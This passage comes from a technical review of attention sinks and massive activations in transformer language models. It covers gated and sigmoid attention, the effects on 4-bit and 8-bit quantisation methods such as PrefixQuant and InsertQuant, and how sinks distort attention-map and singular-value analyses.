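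Under sigmoid attention, the first token's output is still unmixed. It is a shortened copy of the token's own value vector, while later outputs sum several value vectors. If every weight were 0.5, the first output would have the lowest variance instead of the highest. Sigmoid attention therefore removes both the reason for a sink and the usual variance pattern.

Sigmoid attention doesn't reliably improve models. In Gu and colleagues' experiments, it had a slightly lower loss than softmax in small models but a slightly higher one at 1 billion parameters (3.10 compared with 3.07). In Li and colleagues' 152-million-parameter models, trained on 20 billion tokens, sigmoid attention again suppressed the sinks, but the models learned more slowly than those with softmax and ended with a higher validation loss.

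Some models without softmax still treat the BOS token differently from other tokens. Mamba models carry information forward in a compressed state, and a gate controls how strongly each token writes to that state. *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (Jiang and Zhang, 2026) finds that this gate responds unusually strongly to BOS tokens and line breaks. The paper calls this a "state sink" but considers its mechanism distinct from that of an attention sink, because the gate's values don't have to sum to one. The need for a no-op may therefore explain the attention sink but not every special use of a boundary token.

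### Normalising each head's output

Li and colleagues' own proposal keeps softmax and applies an RMSNorm to the output $o$ of each head before the output projection:

$$\hat{o} = \frac{o}{\mathrm{rms}(o)} \odot \lambda$$

The learned scale factors $\lambda$ are shared across heads. The aim is to give every token and head outputs of a similar size, including heads whose outputs would otherwise be small because they average over many tokens. In the 152-million-parameter models, the change reduced attention to the first token and lowered validation loss, averaged over four runs, from 2.781 to 2.742 (perplexity from 16.1 to 15.5). This improvement is several times larger than the variation between runs. The ratio of the first token's largest entry to its average entry, averaged over layers, fell from 83 to 34.

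Li and colleagues take this to confirm that the variance difference causes the sink. But their amplification experiment suggested that an output's direction matters rather than its length, and rescaling changes only the length. After rescaling, the first token's output should still be further from the average direction than a blended output.

The no-op account offers another explanation. In an ordinary head, attending to a token with a short value vector adds almost nothing. Per-head normalisation rescales that output to full size, so the head can no longer use the sink to add almost nothing. It would instead add a nearly constant vector, which later blocks might learn to cancel, but the sink would be much less useful.

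The lower loss doesn't settle the question either. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, made nearly the same change to a 15-billion-parameter model, and perplexity fell from 6.03 to 5.85. They attribute the gain to non-linearity. With nothing between them, a head's value and output projections amount to a single linear map of limited rank, and adding normalisation makes the combination more expressive. This benefit could arise whether or not the sink disappears.

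### Letting a head close its gate

The main change that Qiu and colleagues studied gives each head a direct way to do nothing. They multiply its output $y$ by a gate that depends on the current token's normalised hidden state $x$:

$$y' = y \odot \mathrm{sigmoid}(x W_\theta)$$

A gate near zero suppresses the head's output wherever its attention goes. Several versions of a 15-billion-parameter model, which uses about 2.5 billion parameters for each token, were trained on 400 billion tokens. The table shows the average attention to the first token and the largest activation in each layer's output, averaged over layers.

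| Gate | Average gate value | Attention to first token | Largest activation | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.03 |
| Separate for every entry of each head's output | 0.12 | 4.8% | 94 | 5.76 |
| One number for each head's output | 0.17 | 7.3% | 98 | 5.79 |
| Shared by all heads | 0.27 | 30.1% | 286 | 5.80 |
| On the value vectors instead | 0.22 | 29.7% | 125 | 5.82 |
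| The same for every input | 0.34 | 36.4% | 471 | 5.92 |
| Limited to between 0.5 and 1 | 0.65 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.90 |

In one layer, attention to the first token dropped from 83% to 4%. The last row is the best evidence for the no-op account. A gate whose value can't go below 0.5 adds similar non-linearity but can't turn off a head's output, and the sink stays almost as strong as before.

The gate on the value vectors can shorten the first token's value without a massive activation, so the activation becomes less necessary. But the gate can't turn a head off for one query while leaving it on for another, so the sink still has a use. This fits the idea that massive activations keep the sink's value from affecting other tokens. Qiu and colleagues say that neither this gate nor the shared one reduces attention to the first token, but their own figures show a drop of about a third.

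A closed gate also prevents blending, so these results support the over-mixing account as well. They are harder to explain by self-concentration alone, because the first token still attends only to itself in the gated models. A distinctive first token therefore isn't enough to produce a strong sink if heads can suppress their output without one.

Gated models perform better partly for reasons other than removing the sink. The gate limited to values above 0.5 leaves the sink in place but still achieves nearly half of the best gate's improvement in perplexity.

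The largest difference between the gated and ordinary models appears at long contexts. Qiu and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 3.5 trillion tokens, then trained them further to extend their context to 32,000 tokens. At that length, the gated model scored 79.8 on RULER, a benchmark of long-context tasks, and the ordinary one scored 79.5. When the researchers stretched the context to 128,000 tokens by adjusting RoPE, the scores fell to 58.8 and 31.7 respectively. They suggest that sinks adapt poorly to altered position codes, but they have no rigorous explanation.

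### New designs at longer contexts

Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters that can take in a million tokens, combines gated attention with linear attention, whose memory doesn't grow with the text. In *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (September 2026), Rizwan, Salam and Uddin set out to test such designs, but their models had about 1 million parameters and were trained on 96 tokens at a time and tested on up to 768. The models had to find a value paired with a given key and predict the next token throughout the text.

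| Design | Attention to first token, 96 tokens | Attention to first token, 768 tokens | Correct answers, 96 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Softmax | 31.6% | 12.6% | 32.0% |
| Softmax with gate | 26.1% | 10.3% | 28.1% |
| Linear and gated layers | 18.3% | 7.5% | 6.0% |
| The same, with attention across layers | 20.2% | 4.6% | 5.7% |

Three training runs of the softmax model gave 45.5%, 8.9% and 40.5% at 96 tokens, so Rizwan and colleagues rightly call the gate's effect inconclusive. The two designs with linear layers did no better than guessing on the retrieval task, which makes their weaker sinks hard to interpret. (The attention figures for these designs also cover only two softmax layers.)

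The gates in these models averaged 0.69 after 1,500 training steps, compared with 0.12 in Qiu and colleagues' best model. Gates that stay mostly open don't suppress a head's output, and Qiu and colleagues' model whose gates averaged 0.65 also kept its sink. The small experiment therefore doesn't contradict the larger one.

Changing the training objective had a much clearer effect. When Rizwan and colleagues trained the softmax model only on the final answer, attention to the first token fell from 31.6% to 4.9%, while the share of correct answers stayed about the same. They conclude that the objective produces the sink, not the architecture. Even attention under a causal mask would give

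$$\frac{1}{95}\left(\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{96}\right) \approx 0.044$$

so on this measure the sink is almost completely gone. (Rizwan and colleagues compare their results with an even share of 1%, which is too low because most tokens can attend to fewer than 96 others.)

The no-op account predicts this result, since heads no longer have to avoid harmful updates at positions whose predictions don't count. But those positions also receive much less training, and the average includes all of them. Their attention may be close to even because training put little pressure on it to change.

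Rizwan and colleagues also varied how predictable the text was. The softmax model gave the first token 9.5% of its attention when 15% of the text's tokens were replaced at random, and 43.8% when half were replaced. This again fits the no-op account, because heads have less worth attending to in more random text. But each figure comes from a single run, and at the higher noise level, runs that differed only in random seed varied by slightly more than the difference between these two figures.

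## What do massive activations mean for low-bit quantisation?

Massive activations do no obvious harm at full precision, but they make a model harder to compress. Language models usually run on 16-bit numbers. Quantisation replaces these with integers of 8 or 4 bits, which take up less memory and multiply faster. *PrefixQuant* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used 4-bit weights and activations to make Llama-2-7B read a prompt 2.7 times as fast and generate text 2.2 times as fast on a consumer graphics card.

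The simplest scheme divides every number in a group by a step size $s$ and rounds the result to an integer. Multiplying by $s$ again gives back an approximation of the original:

$$\hat{x} = s\cdot\mathrm{round}(x/s), \qquad s = \frac{\max|x|}{2^{N-1}-1}$$

With $N = 8$ bits, the integers run from −127 to 127, and with 4 bits, from −7 to 7. The largest absolute value in the group determines the step size for all the numbers in it.

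| Largest value | Bits | Step | Values that become zero |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 8 | 0.04 | below 0.02 |
| 1,000 | 8 | 7.9 | below 3.9 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.71 | below 0.36 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 143 | below 71 |

If the largest value in a group is 5, 8-bit quantisation turns the ordinary entries 0.3, −1.2 and 4.8 into 0.31, −1.18 and 4.80. If the group also contains a massive activation of 1,000, they become 0, 0 and 7.9 with 8 bits, and all three become zero with 4 bits.

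### One scale for all tokens or one for each

The damage depends on which numbers share a scale. The cheapest choice is a single scale for a whole tensor, here the array of all the tokens' vectors at one point in the model. A program can then multiply the integers and apply the scales of the activations and weights once at the end:

$$XW \approx s_X s_W\, X_{\mathrm{int}} W_{\mathrm{int}}$$

The developer can fix the scale $s_X$ in advance from sample texts, or the program can recompute it for each input, which takes time. Using a separate scale for each token takes even longer, but it stops a massive activation in one token from affecting how the other tokens' activations are rounded.

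Son, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Prefixing Attention Sinks can Mitigate Activation Outliers for Large Language Model Quantization*, compared these options with 8-bit weights and activations. These are their perplexities on WikiText:

| Model | Full precision | Fixed scale per tensor | Recomputed scale per tensor | Scale per token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B | 5.47 | 9,250 | 8.01 | 5.47 |
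| Llama-3-8B | 6.13 | 9,759 | 23.86 | 6.22 |
| Mistral-7B | 5.25 | 85.51 | 67.86 | 5.30 |
| OPT-6.7B | 10.86 | 11.45 | 11.73 | 11.20 |
| BLOOM-7B | 11.37 | 11.93 | 11.81 | 11.47 |

8-bit quantisation does almost no damage when each token has its own scale, so nearly all of the damage to the Llama and Mistral models at 8 bits comes from sharing a scale between tokens. OPT and BLOOM degrade little under any of the three options.

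At 4 bits, separate scales are no longer enough. In Chen, Liu and colleagues' tests, plain rounding with a scale for each token raised Llama-3-8B's perplexity from 6.14 to 1,282. They also found that two of 2,048 tokens accounted for 94.7% of the 4-bit error in the output of layer 1 of Llama-2-7B.

That percentage probably overstates the harm, because it is based on squared error. An error of 50 in an entry of 2,500 adds a lot to the squared error but hardly changes the direction of the hidden state. But the error at the first token still matters for the rest of the text, because later tokens attend to that token's keys and values.

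### Where the large values meet the rounding

RMSNorm shrinks a massive activation in the residual stream before it reaches the next matrix. In a vector of 4,096 entries, no entry can exceed 64 after normalisation, before the learned scale factors are applied. A value of 64 is still large enough to cause trouble, because it makes the 4-bit step about 9. In Llama-2-7B, the scale factors reduce the largest entry to 1.26 in the attention block of layer 2. That reduction may not help with methods that move the scale factors into the weights before quantising the activations.

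The down-projection of a feed-forward block has no such protection, because it reads the neurons' activations directly. In layer 1 of Llama-2-7B, where the sink neuron writes the massive activation, Chen, Liu and colleagues found inputs above 1,500. When they kept the tokens responsible out of the tensor, the largest remaining input was about 0.07. A shared 8-bit scale based on 1,500 has a step of about 12, so all the other tokens' inputs round to zero.

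Only a few down-projections have this problem. In *KVSink*, Su and Yuan (2025) found extreme inputs to the down-projections in the early and late layers of Llama-2-7B, where feed-forward blocks write and remove the massive activations, but not in the layers between them.

In the KV cache, by contrast, the sink tokens' keys and values are unusually small. When Su and Yuan quantised the cache of Llama-2-7B to 4 bits with scales fixed in advance, leaving out the sink tokens reduced the mean squared error by 81% for keys and 68% for values. When the scales were recomputed for each token, the sink tokens had no effect on the others.

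A small key can widen the range of a group if the other keys are all far from zero. Suppose one entry of the key lies between 8 and 12 for every ordinary token. A 4-bit scheme that covers only this range has 15 steps of 0.27. If the first token's key is close to zero in that entry, the range becomes 0 to 12 and the step size grows to 0.8.

This explanation works for keys, which have entries that are large in most tokens, but not for values, which have no such entries. The values of ordinary tokens presumably lie on both sides of zero, so adding numbers near zero doesn't widen their range. The 68% improvement for values must therefore have another cause, perhaps a few layers in which the sink tokens' values are large.

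### Massive activations and outlier features

The outlier features that Dettmers and colleagues described in 2022 also make models hard to quantise. They are moderately large and occur in the same few entries of the hidden state in most tokens. Massive activations are also limited to a few entries, but they occur in very few tokens and can be hundreds of times larger than outlier features, as Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024) observed in *IntactKV*. Papers on compression also call massive activations "token-wise outliers", "activation spikes" or "massive outliers", and some use "outlier" for both phenomena.

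A remedy for entries that are large in every token can fail on entries that are large in only one. SmoothQuant divides an entry by the same constant in every token and multiplies the matching weights by that constant, which leaves the product unchanged. If an entry is about 20 in every token, dividing by 10 reduces it to about 2, which is easier to quantise. But if it is 1,000 in one token and about 0.5 in the rest, dividing by 500 to bring the 1,000 down to 2 also reduces the ordinary values to about 0.001, which rounds to zero, and makes the matching weights 500 times larger.

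Son and colleagues compared SmoothQuant with their own method, which places a few sink tokens before the text. The table gives perplexities for 8-bit models with a fixed scale per tensor.

| Model | Full precision | Plain rounding | SmoothQuant | Sink tokens in front |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B | 5.47 | 9,250 | 15,440 | 5.98 |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.13 | 9,759 | 14,023 | 7.41 |
| Mistral-7B | 5.25 | 85.51 | 618.27 | 5.84 |
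| OPT-6.7B | 10.86 | 11.45 | 10.85 | 11.00 |
| BLOOM-7B | 11.37 | 11.93 | 11.55 | 11.50 |

SmoothQuant fully restores OPT's performance but doesn't help the three Llama and Mistral models at all. The prefix rescues those three. We would expect this if the main problem is outlier features in OPT and massive activations in the others.

### Rotation

Another approach multiplies each token's vector by an orthogonal matrix $H$, often a Hadamard matrix, whose entries all have the same size. Multiplying the weights by its transpose cancels the effect:

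$$xW = (xH)(H^{\top}W)$$

If a vector of $n$ entries has one entry of size $M$ and the rest are close to zero, the rotation spreads it out, so that every entry has a size of about $M/\sqrt{n}$. For an input of 1,500 to a down-projection with 11,008 neurons, this gives

$$\frac{1500}{\sqrt{11008}} \approx 14.3$$

and Chen, Liu and colleagues indeed measured a maximum of nearly 15 after rotation.

Rotation works well for outlier features, which take up a few entries of every token. It only partly fixes massive activations because it can't move anything from one token to another. The rotated vector has the same norm as before, and the ordinary tokens' inputs still don't exceed about 0.07. With a maximum of 15, a 4-bit scale shared across tokens has a step of 2.1, which still rounds all of those inputs to zero.

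Rotation does much better with a scale for each token. QuaRot, which uses rotation, gave Llama-2-7B a perplexity of 6.19 at 4 bits.

### Putting the sink in front of the text

A sink at the start usually prevents others from forming, and the prefix methods rely on this. The full-precision model processes a few sink tokens once, and the quantised model loads their keys and values into its cache. Later tokens attend to this prefix. The massive activations occur only during the full-precision run, so they never enter the quantised tensors.

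Son and colleagues build the prefix one token at a time, always adding the token that most reduces the quantisation error on a sample text, and stop when a new token no longer halves the error. They then train the prefix's keys and values directly, which may be why some of their 8-bit models have a slightly lower perplexity than the full-precision originals. Chen, Liu and colleagues count which tokens most often have massive activations. For Llama-2-7B, this takes 12 seconds and gives a full stop and a line break, to which they add the BOS token. For Llama-3-8B, the prefix is the BOS token alone.

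They also measured how much each part of their method contributes. With 4-bit weights, activations and cache, and a scale for each token, rotation lowered Llama-3-8B's perplexity from 1,282 to 25.0. Better scales then brought it to 11.7, the prefix to 7.53 and fine-tuning to 7.23. With a fixed scale per tensor, the prefix alone lowered perplexity from 141 to 7.93. The fixed scale, which takes less computation, is thus almost as good as a scale for each token once a single token is placed in the prefix.

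Even with the prefix and fine-tuning, the 4-bit model scored 56.0% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 62.1% at full precision.

### Keeping the sink's cache exact

Quantisation can also harm a sink by changing its key. Earlier, an invented head gave the first token a score of 8.5 and each of 63 other tokens 2.7, so the first token received 84% of the attention. If rounding lowers its score by 10%, its share becomes

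$$\frac{e^{7.65}}{e^{7.65} + 63\,e^{2.7}} \approx 0.69$$

The other tokens' combined share of attention rises from 16% to 31%, so a head that was nearly idle now adds about twice as much to the residual stream. Every later token that uses the sink has the same problem.

Liu and colleagues avoid this by taking the BOS token's keys and values from the full-precision model. One saved copy is exact for every text that starts with BOS. The benefit depends on how much the quantisation harms the model. With 3-bit weights and plain rounding, the saved copy lowered Llama-2-7B's perplexity on web text from 8.97 to 8.61, compared with 7.28 at full precision. With rotation and 4-bit weights and activations, it lowered Llama-3-8B's perplexity on WikiText from 8.21 to 7.54. PrefixQuant reached almost the same perplexity, 7.53, before fine-tuning, as expected, since for this model both methods put a full-precision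 BOS token in front of the text.

They also prove an upper bound on the error in a head's output, and this bound is lower when the sink tokens' keys and values are exact. But the bound doesn't include the attention weights, so it can't explain why an exact key for the first token should help more than an exact key for any other token.

Keeping only the first few tokens at full precision misses sinks that form later in the text. Su and Yuan find these sinks by selecting the tokens with the largest values in one entry of the hidden state, at the layer where massive activations appear. They tested this on Llama-2-70B with the key-value cache quantised to 4 bits using fixed scales. Keeping the first five tokens at full precision gave a perplexity of 59.5, while keeping the five tokens selected by their method brought it to within 2.5 of the full-precision value.

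They then added the same selection to KVQuant, which already keeps the first token exact. With the cache at 2 bits, perplexity fell from 7.46 to 6.52 in Llama-2-7B and from 16.26 to 5.10 in Llama-2-13B. The drop in Llama-2-13B is surprising because Sun and colleagues found massive activations in that model only at the first token. But Chen, Liu and colleagues list "the" and the full stop as outlier tokens in Llama-2-13B, so it may have more sinks than the earlier examples showed.

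Llama-3-8B also improved, from 7.31 to 6.77, even though Chen and Liu's group found outliers only at its first token. Some of the benefit may therefore come from keeping a few tokens exact, whether or not they are sinks. *Accurate KV Cache Quantization with Outlier Tokens Tracing* (2025) takes a similar approach during text generation. It moves outlier tokens to a small full-precision store and fills their places in the quantised cache with average values, so that the outliers can't affect the scale.

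### Replacing the sink with stored vectors

The most recent comparison is in *Massive Spikes in LLMs are Bias Vectors* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026). A sink token's normalised hidden state is nearly constant. In Llama-2-7B, its entries vary about 10,000 times less than those of ordinary tokens. The model therefore doesn't need to compute it each time.

InsertQuant detects the sink token and zeroes the token's input to the down-projection, so the massive activation never forms. In later layers it inserts stored keys and values for that token, and near the end of the model it restores the token's hidden state. The extra steps add 4.7% to the running time.

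They tested four models with 4-bit weights, activations and cache, using a fixed scale per tensor for the activations. PrefixQuant and InsertQuant both include rotation, so the table shows how much they add to it. These are the perplexities on WikiText, without fine-tuning:

| Model | Full precision | Plain rounding | Rotation | PrefixQuant | InsertQuant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 7.81 | 7,127 | 59.68 | 10.14 | 10.96 |
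| Llama-2-7B | 5.47 | 5,860 | 424.73 | 6.21 | 6.31 |
| Llama-2-70B | 3.32 | 1,353 | 9.64 | 4.38 | 4.83 |
| Mistral-7B | 5.32 | 135,012 | 55.91 | 5.89 | 6.12 |

On eight multiple-choice tasks, models quantised by plain rounding answered 35% to 36% of questions correctly, the same as random guessing. With PrefixQuant, accuracy was 2 to 4 percentage points below full precision. Massive activations therefore account for most of the drop in accuracy at 4 bits, but other sources of error remain, especially in the smallest model.

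InsertQuant has slightly worse perplexity than PrefixQuant, but it doesn't need a sink token that can be placed before the input. That matters for vision transformers, where the sinks are image patches. On a sample of images, the vision transformer DINOv2 ViT-B classified 85% correctly at full precision. With 8-bit weights and activations, it classified 6% correctly after plain rounding and 74% with InsertQuant. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (2026) notes that massive activations in multimodal models can occur at uninformative audio or image tokens in the middle of the input, so these models may also need a similar method.

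The stored vectors can also be used to test whether a sink token carries information about the text. Replacing the token's computed state with the stored one hardly changed perplexity in any of the four unquantised models. Mistral-7B's accuracy did fall from 66.9% to 65.8%, so Chen, Lee and colleagues slightly overstate the result when they say the replacement preserves performance perfectly.

### Training models that don't need these repairs

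A model without massive activations shouldn't need a prefix or stored vectors, and Chen, Lee and colleagues say their method is unnecessary for models designed to suppress these activations. Gated attention, for instance, reduced the average largest activation from 1,053 to 94. If these values set the quantisation scale, the 8-bit step would shrink from 8.3 to 0.74.

This is only an indirect sign that such models are easier to quantise. These activations are in the residual stream, which RMSNorm rescales, while the worst rounding errors in Llama-2-7B arise at the input to a down-projection. A direct test would quantise two large models that differ only in the gate and compare how much accuracy each loses. Bondarenko and colleagues' results for gates and the clipped softmax come from smaller models that predate the current designs. Su and colleagues also list outlier-safe pre-training, a method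 by Park and colleagues that aims specifically to produce robust 4-bit models.

Low-bit quantisation is still difficult if a model loses its attention sink but keeps its massive activation. The models that Sun and colleagues trained only on long contexts have weak sinks but very large activations, so they could be harder to quantise than ordinary models. Their models with extra normalisation should be easier to quantise, even though they keep their sinks. However, normalising a feed-forward block's output doesn't limit the input to its down-projection, so that input could still be hard to quantise.

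### What value non-mixing could add

Value non-mixing can partly explain why a prefix works. The first token of the text can now attend to the prefix as well as to itself, so it should no longer develop massive activations. It doesn't explain why a full stop in the prefix also prevents massive activations at later full stops.

The account also predicts cases where a quantisation method that protects only the first few positions would miss some massive activations. If a text without a BOS token opens with the same token many times, every repeat can develop massive activations, as happens in Llama-3.2-3B. If a program packs several texts into one sequence and masks attention between them, the first token of each text attends only to itself, so each text should have its own massive activations.

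Very long repetitions, such as the roughly 1,000 repeats that created a sink in Llama-2-7B, could also create new massive activations despite a prefix. If the quantised model recomputes a shared scale for each input, they would spoil the rounding of all the other tokens. With a fixed scale, the model would cut them off at the largest value the scale allows. This might do little harm, since Yona and colleagues suppressed the same activations on purpose without much effect on benchmark scores.

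Nobody seems to have tested these predictions on a quantised model. Kiya and colleagues did not measure quantisation error, perplexity or accuracy, and they say that a link between value non-mixing and quantisation needs separate experiments. Existing methods can find the affected tokens by the size of their activations, without an explanation of why those activations are so large. The account would be more useful if it helped developers choose test texts that expose failures, or train models in which the first token's unmixed value no longer leads to a massive activation.

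## How should attention layers be read, given the sink?

Researchers often use attention maps to see which tokens a model draws on. In a head with a sink, however, a high attention weight, such as 90%, usually does not mean that the head is using information from the attended token.

### Weight is not contribution

The size of a token's contribution to a head's output is its attention weight times the length of its value vector after the output projection. A token with a weight of 0.9 and a vector of length 0.1 contributes 0.09, while a token with a weight of 0.1 and a vector of length 5 contributes 0.5. The second token contributes more than five times as much, even though it would barely show up on an attention map.

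Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, turned this point into a method. (Goro Kobayashi is also an author of the paper on self-concentration.) They rewrote the output of a head as

$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{i,j}\, f(x_j), \qquad f(x) = (xW_V + b_V)\,W_O$$

where $b_V$ is a bias that BERT adds to its values. Instead of the weight $\alpha_{i,j}$, they measured the length of the whole term, $\lVert \alpha_{i,j} f(x_j)\rVert$. This is called norm-based analysis.

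They applied it to BERT on 992 passages from Wikipedia. Judged by weight, the special tokens and punctuation dominated the attention. Judged by the length of the term, these tokens contributed little. The reason is that weight and vector length tend to offset each other for these tokens, as the rank correlations between the two show:

| Token | Correlation between weight and vector length |
| --- | --- |
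| Separator token | −0.69 |
| Classification token at the start | −0.34 |
| Commas and full stops | −0.25 |
| All others | −0.06 |

Earlier work had found that changing BERT's attention to the separator hardly affects its predictions, which makes sense if the separator's vector is short. Common words also have shorter vectors in BERT, which reduces their contribution. A word's frequency rank correlated at 0.75 with the length of its vector but at only 0.06 with its attention weight.

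Kobayashi and colleagues also tested the method on a task with known answers. They used attention in a German–English translation model to match German words with their English counterparts, and vector norms gave more accurate matches than weights alone.

*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* still measures how much a head mixes tokens by the entropy of its attention weights, which is high when attention is spread out. The paper acknowledges that a sink head and a head that always attends to the previous token both have low entropy. But the sink head may add almost nothing, while the other may copy a full-sized value vector. Measuring the length of each head's output would help tell them apart.

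*Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* describes a classifier that detects false statements using scores from attention maps alone. The classifier relies mainly on sinks with long value vectors, so even a method that does not use value vectors as input seems to work best where the sink contributes to the attention output.

Norms have limits too. Two long contributions can cancel if they point in opposite directions, and a short one can matter if later layers are sensitive to its direction. A long contribution can also be the same in every text, and then its length doesn't measure how much information it carries.

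### The sink as a volume control

The BOS token is the extreme case. If every input starts with it, the causal mask guarantees that its hidden state in each layer is the same for every prompt. Its projected value vector in a given head is therefore a constant, $b$. Write $s_i$ for the attention weight that position $i$ gives to BOS. The head's output is then

$$y_i = s_i\, b + (1-s_i)\,\bar{y}_i, \qquad \bar{y}_i = \sum_{j=2}^{i} \frac{\alpha_{i,j}}{1-s_i}\, v_j W_O$$

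The vector $\bar{y}_i$ is the output the head would produce if BOS were missing and the other weights were scaled up to sum to one. Attending to BOS adds a fixed vector to the output and scales down the contribution of the other tokens.

When $b$ is short, only the scaling of $\bar{y}_i$ by one minus the sink weight matters. Suppose that $\bar{y}_i$ has length 4. With a sink weight of 0.95, the head adds a vector of length 0.2, and with a sink weight of 0.5, it adds one of length 2. Both would look like strong sinks on an attention map, but the head's effect is ten times larger in the second case.

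It therefore helps to read how a head splits its attention among the non-sink tokens separately from the total they receive, which shows how much the split matters. If a head gives 0.90 to BOS, 0.08 to one token and 0.02 to another, the two non-sink tokens receive 10% of the attention, split 4 to 1.

The amount of mixing varies between texts. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* compares the prompts with the strongest and weakest sinks among 20,000 educational web texts. In Pythia-410M, these prompts differed mainly in the middle and late layers, while the amount of mixing in the early layers barely changed. The paper attributes the variation to input complexity. But the prompts were selected by sink strength, so the comparison shows only that the strength varies, not why.

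The paper also reports that the massive activation appears at the same layer whatever the input, and suggests that the cause is therefore architectural. But under causal masking, a BOS token in first position attends only to itself, so its activations must be the same for every input.

Although $b$ is constant, $s_i$ can carry information because it depends on the query at position $i$, which depends on the text. If $b$ has a large enough norm, later layers can estimate $s_i$ from how far the head has moved the residual stream in the direction of $b$. Each head can pass on one number per token this way. A BOS sink can therefore mark tokens, but the information in the mark comes from the tokens that attend to BOS.

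The fixed vector may itself be useful. In OpenAI's gpt-oss models, the extra term in the softmax denominator scales down a head's output without adding a vector, so these models should have less need for a sink at BOS. Yet *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* still finds BOS sinks and massive activations in gpt-oss-20B, mainly in the middle layers. The paper hypothesizes that the model needs them to add a fixed vector, which the extra term can't do.

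### Which sinks carry information?

Two lines of work might seem to contradict the idea that the first token carries no information about the text. The first, *Attention Sinks and Outlier Features* (Zhang, Khan and Papyan, 2025), argues that models use sinks to "catch, tag, and release" tokens. A sink catches the attention of a group of tokens and adds the same vector, the tag, to each. Later layers can then use the tag to treat those tokens as a group.

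They illustrate the idea with a two-layer attention model that must average the numbers after a separator. For the input 7, 3, separator, 4, 8, the answer is 6. In the first layer, 4 and 8 give nearly all their attention to the separator, which tags them by adding a very large value to one entry of their hidden states. The causal mask prevents 7 and 3 from attending to the separator, so they stay untagged. In the second layer, the last token attends only to tagged tokens and averages their numbers.

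The tag in this model is the same in every sequence, so the information is in which tokens receive it, just as $s_i$ can carry information when $b$ can't. The separator has an advantage over BOS because its position already divides the text into tokens that can attend to it and tokens that can't. Every token can attend to BOS, so a tag from BOS can distinguish tokens only if their queries differ.

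Zhang and colleagues' evidence from a language model comes from Phi-3 Medium. In one early head with two sinks, the outputs formed clusters according to which sink each token attended to, and similar clusters appeared much deeper in the model. They also compared ways of removing half of the model's weights. When the method destroyed some of the sinks, the model gained less from extra examples in the prompt on MMLU, a broad knowledge test. This is weak evidence that the model needs the tags, since those methods may also have damaged it in other ways.

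The paper proposes the mechanism for sinks at later tokens, and its authors expect earlier accounts to be right about the sink at the first token. The version presented at NeurIPS in 2025, *Attention Sinks*, also calls the first token a prompt-independent sink and punctuation a prompt-dependent one. It reports that tags carry meaningful information, such as whether a statement is true. A full stop could supply such information directly, because it can attend to the statement before it.

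If the full stop has a massive activation, its normalised hidden state, and so its value vector, would also be nearly constant and could carry little information about the statement. The truth of the statement would then have to show up in the attention weights, or the tag would have to come from a sink without a massive activation. Such differences between sinks may be common. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) concludes that the secondary sinks in some models are fundamentally different from BOS sinks.

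Zhu and colleagues, whose BOS Summary is the other apparent counterexample, agree that BOS normally carries no information about the input. They therefore let it attend to the whole prompt at one layer. They tested this change on four models that handle images and text, always asking the model to reason step by step. The table shows average accuracy on four benchmarks.

| Model | Unchanged | With BOS Summary |
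| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 72.6% | 74.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 77.3% | 78.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 67.0% | 68.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 72.7% | 73.9% |

The gains are about as large as the reported standard deviations. Some of them may also come from choosing the layer by its effect on accuracy. Zhu and colleagues mention that for a related method, OutRo, relaxing the mask alone improved results only marginally on questions about video and sound. At most, these results show that the first token can be made to carry information about the prompt.

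### Why position 1 distorts averages

The first token's hidden state can also distort statistics computed over the whole sequence, because its norm is large enough to dominate the result. Such statistics are meant to describe how attention mixes tokens, but the first token takes no part in that mixing because attention acts on it as a fixed linear map.

One example is the "compression valley", a drop in the variety of hidden states in a model's middle layers. To measure it, researchers stack a text's hidden states into a matrix $X$ with one row per token. The matrix's singular values $\sigma_k$ show how much of the total squared length lies along each of a set of perpendicular directions. The entropy of these shares is

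$$H(X) = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k, \qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k^2}{\sum_m \sigma_m^2}$$

It is close to zero if a single direction dominates and high if the hidden states spread over many directions.

In this invented example with 64 tokens, the first hidden state has a length of 1,000 and the 63 ordinary ones each have a length of 10. All 64 are perpendicular to each other, so the ordinary tokens are as varied as they can be. In a late layer, the ordinary hidden states have grown to a length of 100, but nothing else has changed. The table also compares the average hidden states of two texts that share only the BOS token.

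| Measure | Middle layer, all tokens | Late layer, all tokens | Either layer, without position 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of the main direction | 99.4% | 61% | 1.6% |
| Entropy | 0.06 | 2.27 | 4.14 |
| Cosine similarity of the two texts | 0.994 | 0.61 | 0 |
| Average length | 25.5 | 114 | 10 (middle), 100 (late) |

Including position 1 produces patterns that are not true of the ordinary tokens. The middle layer seems to have collapsed into one direction, the late layer seems to have partly recovered, and two unrelated texts look almost identical.

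*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* proves that a very long first row must have this effect. Projecting every row onto the direction of the first one gives a lower bound on the largest singular value:

$$\sigma_1^2 \ge \lVert x_1\rVert^2 + \sum_{i\ge 2} \lVert x_i\rVert^2\cos^2\theta_i$$

Here $x_i$ is the hidden state at position $i$ and $\theta_i$ is its angle to $x_1$. If $\lVert x_1\rVert^2$ is much larger than the sum of the other squared lengths, the matrix of hidden states is close to rank one, whatever directions the others point in. In the middle layers of Pythia-410M, the first token accounted for nearly all of the largest singular value.

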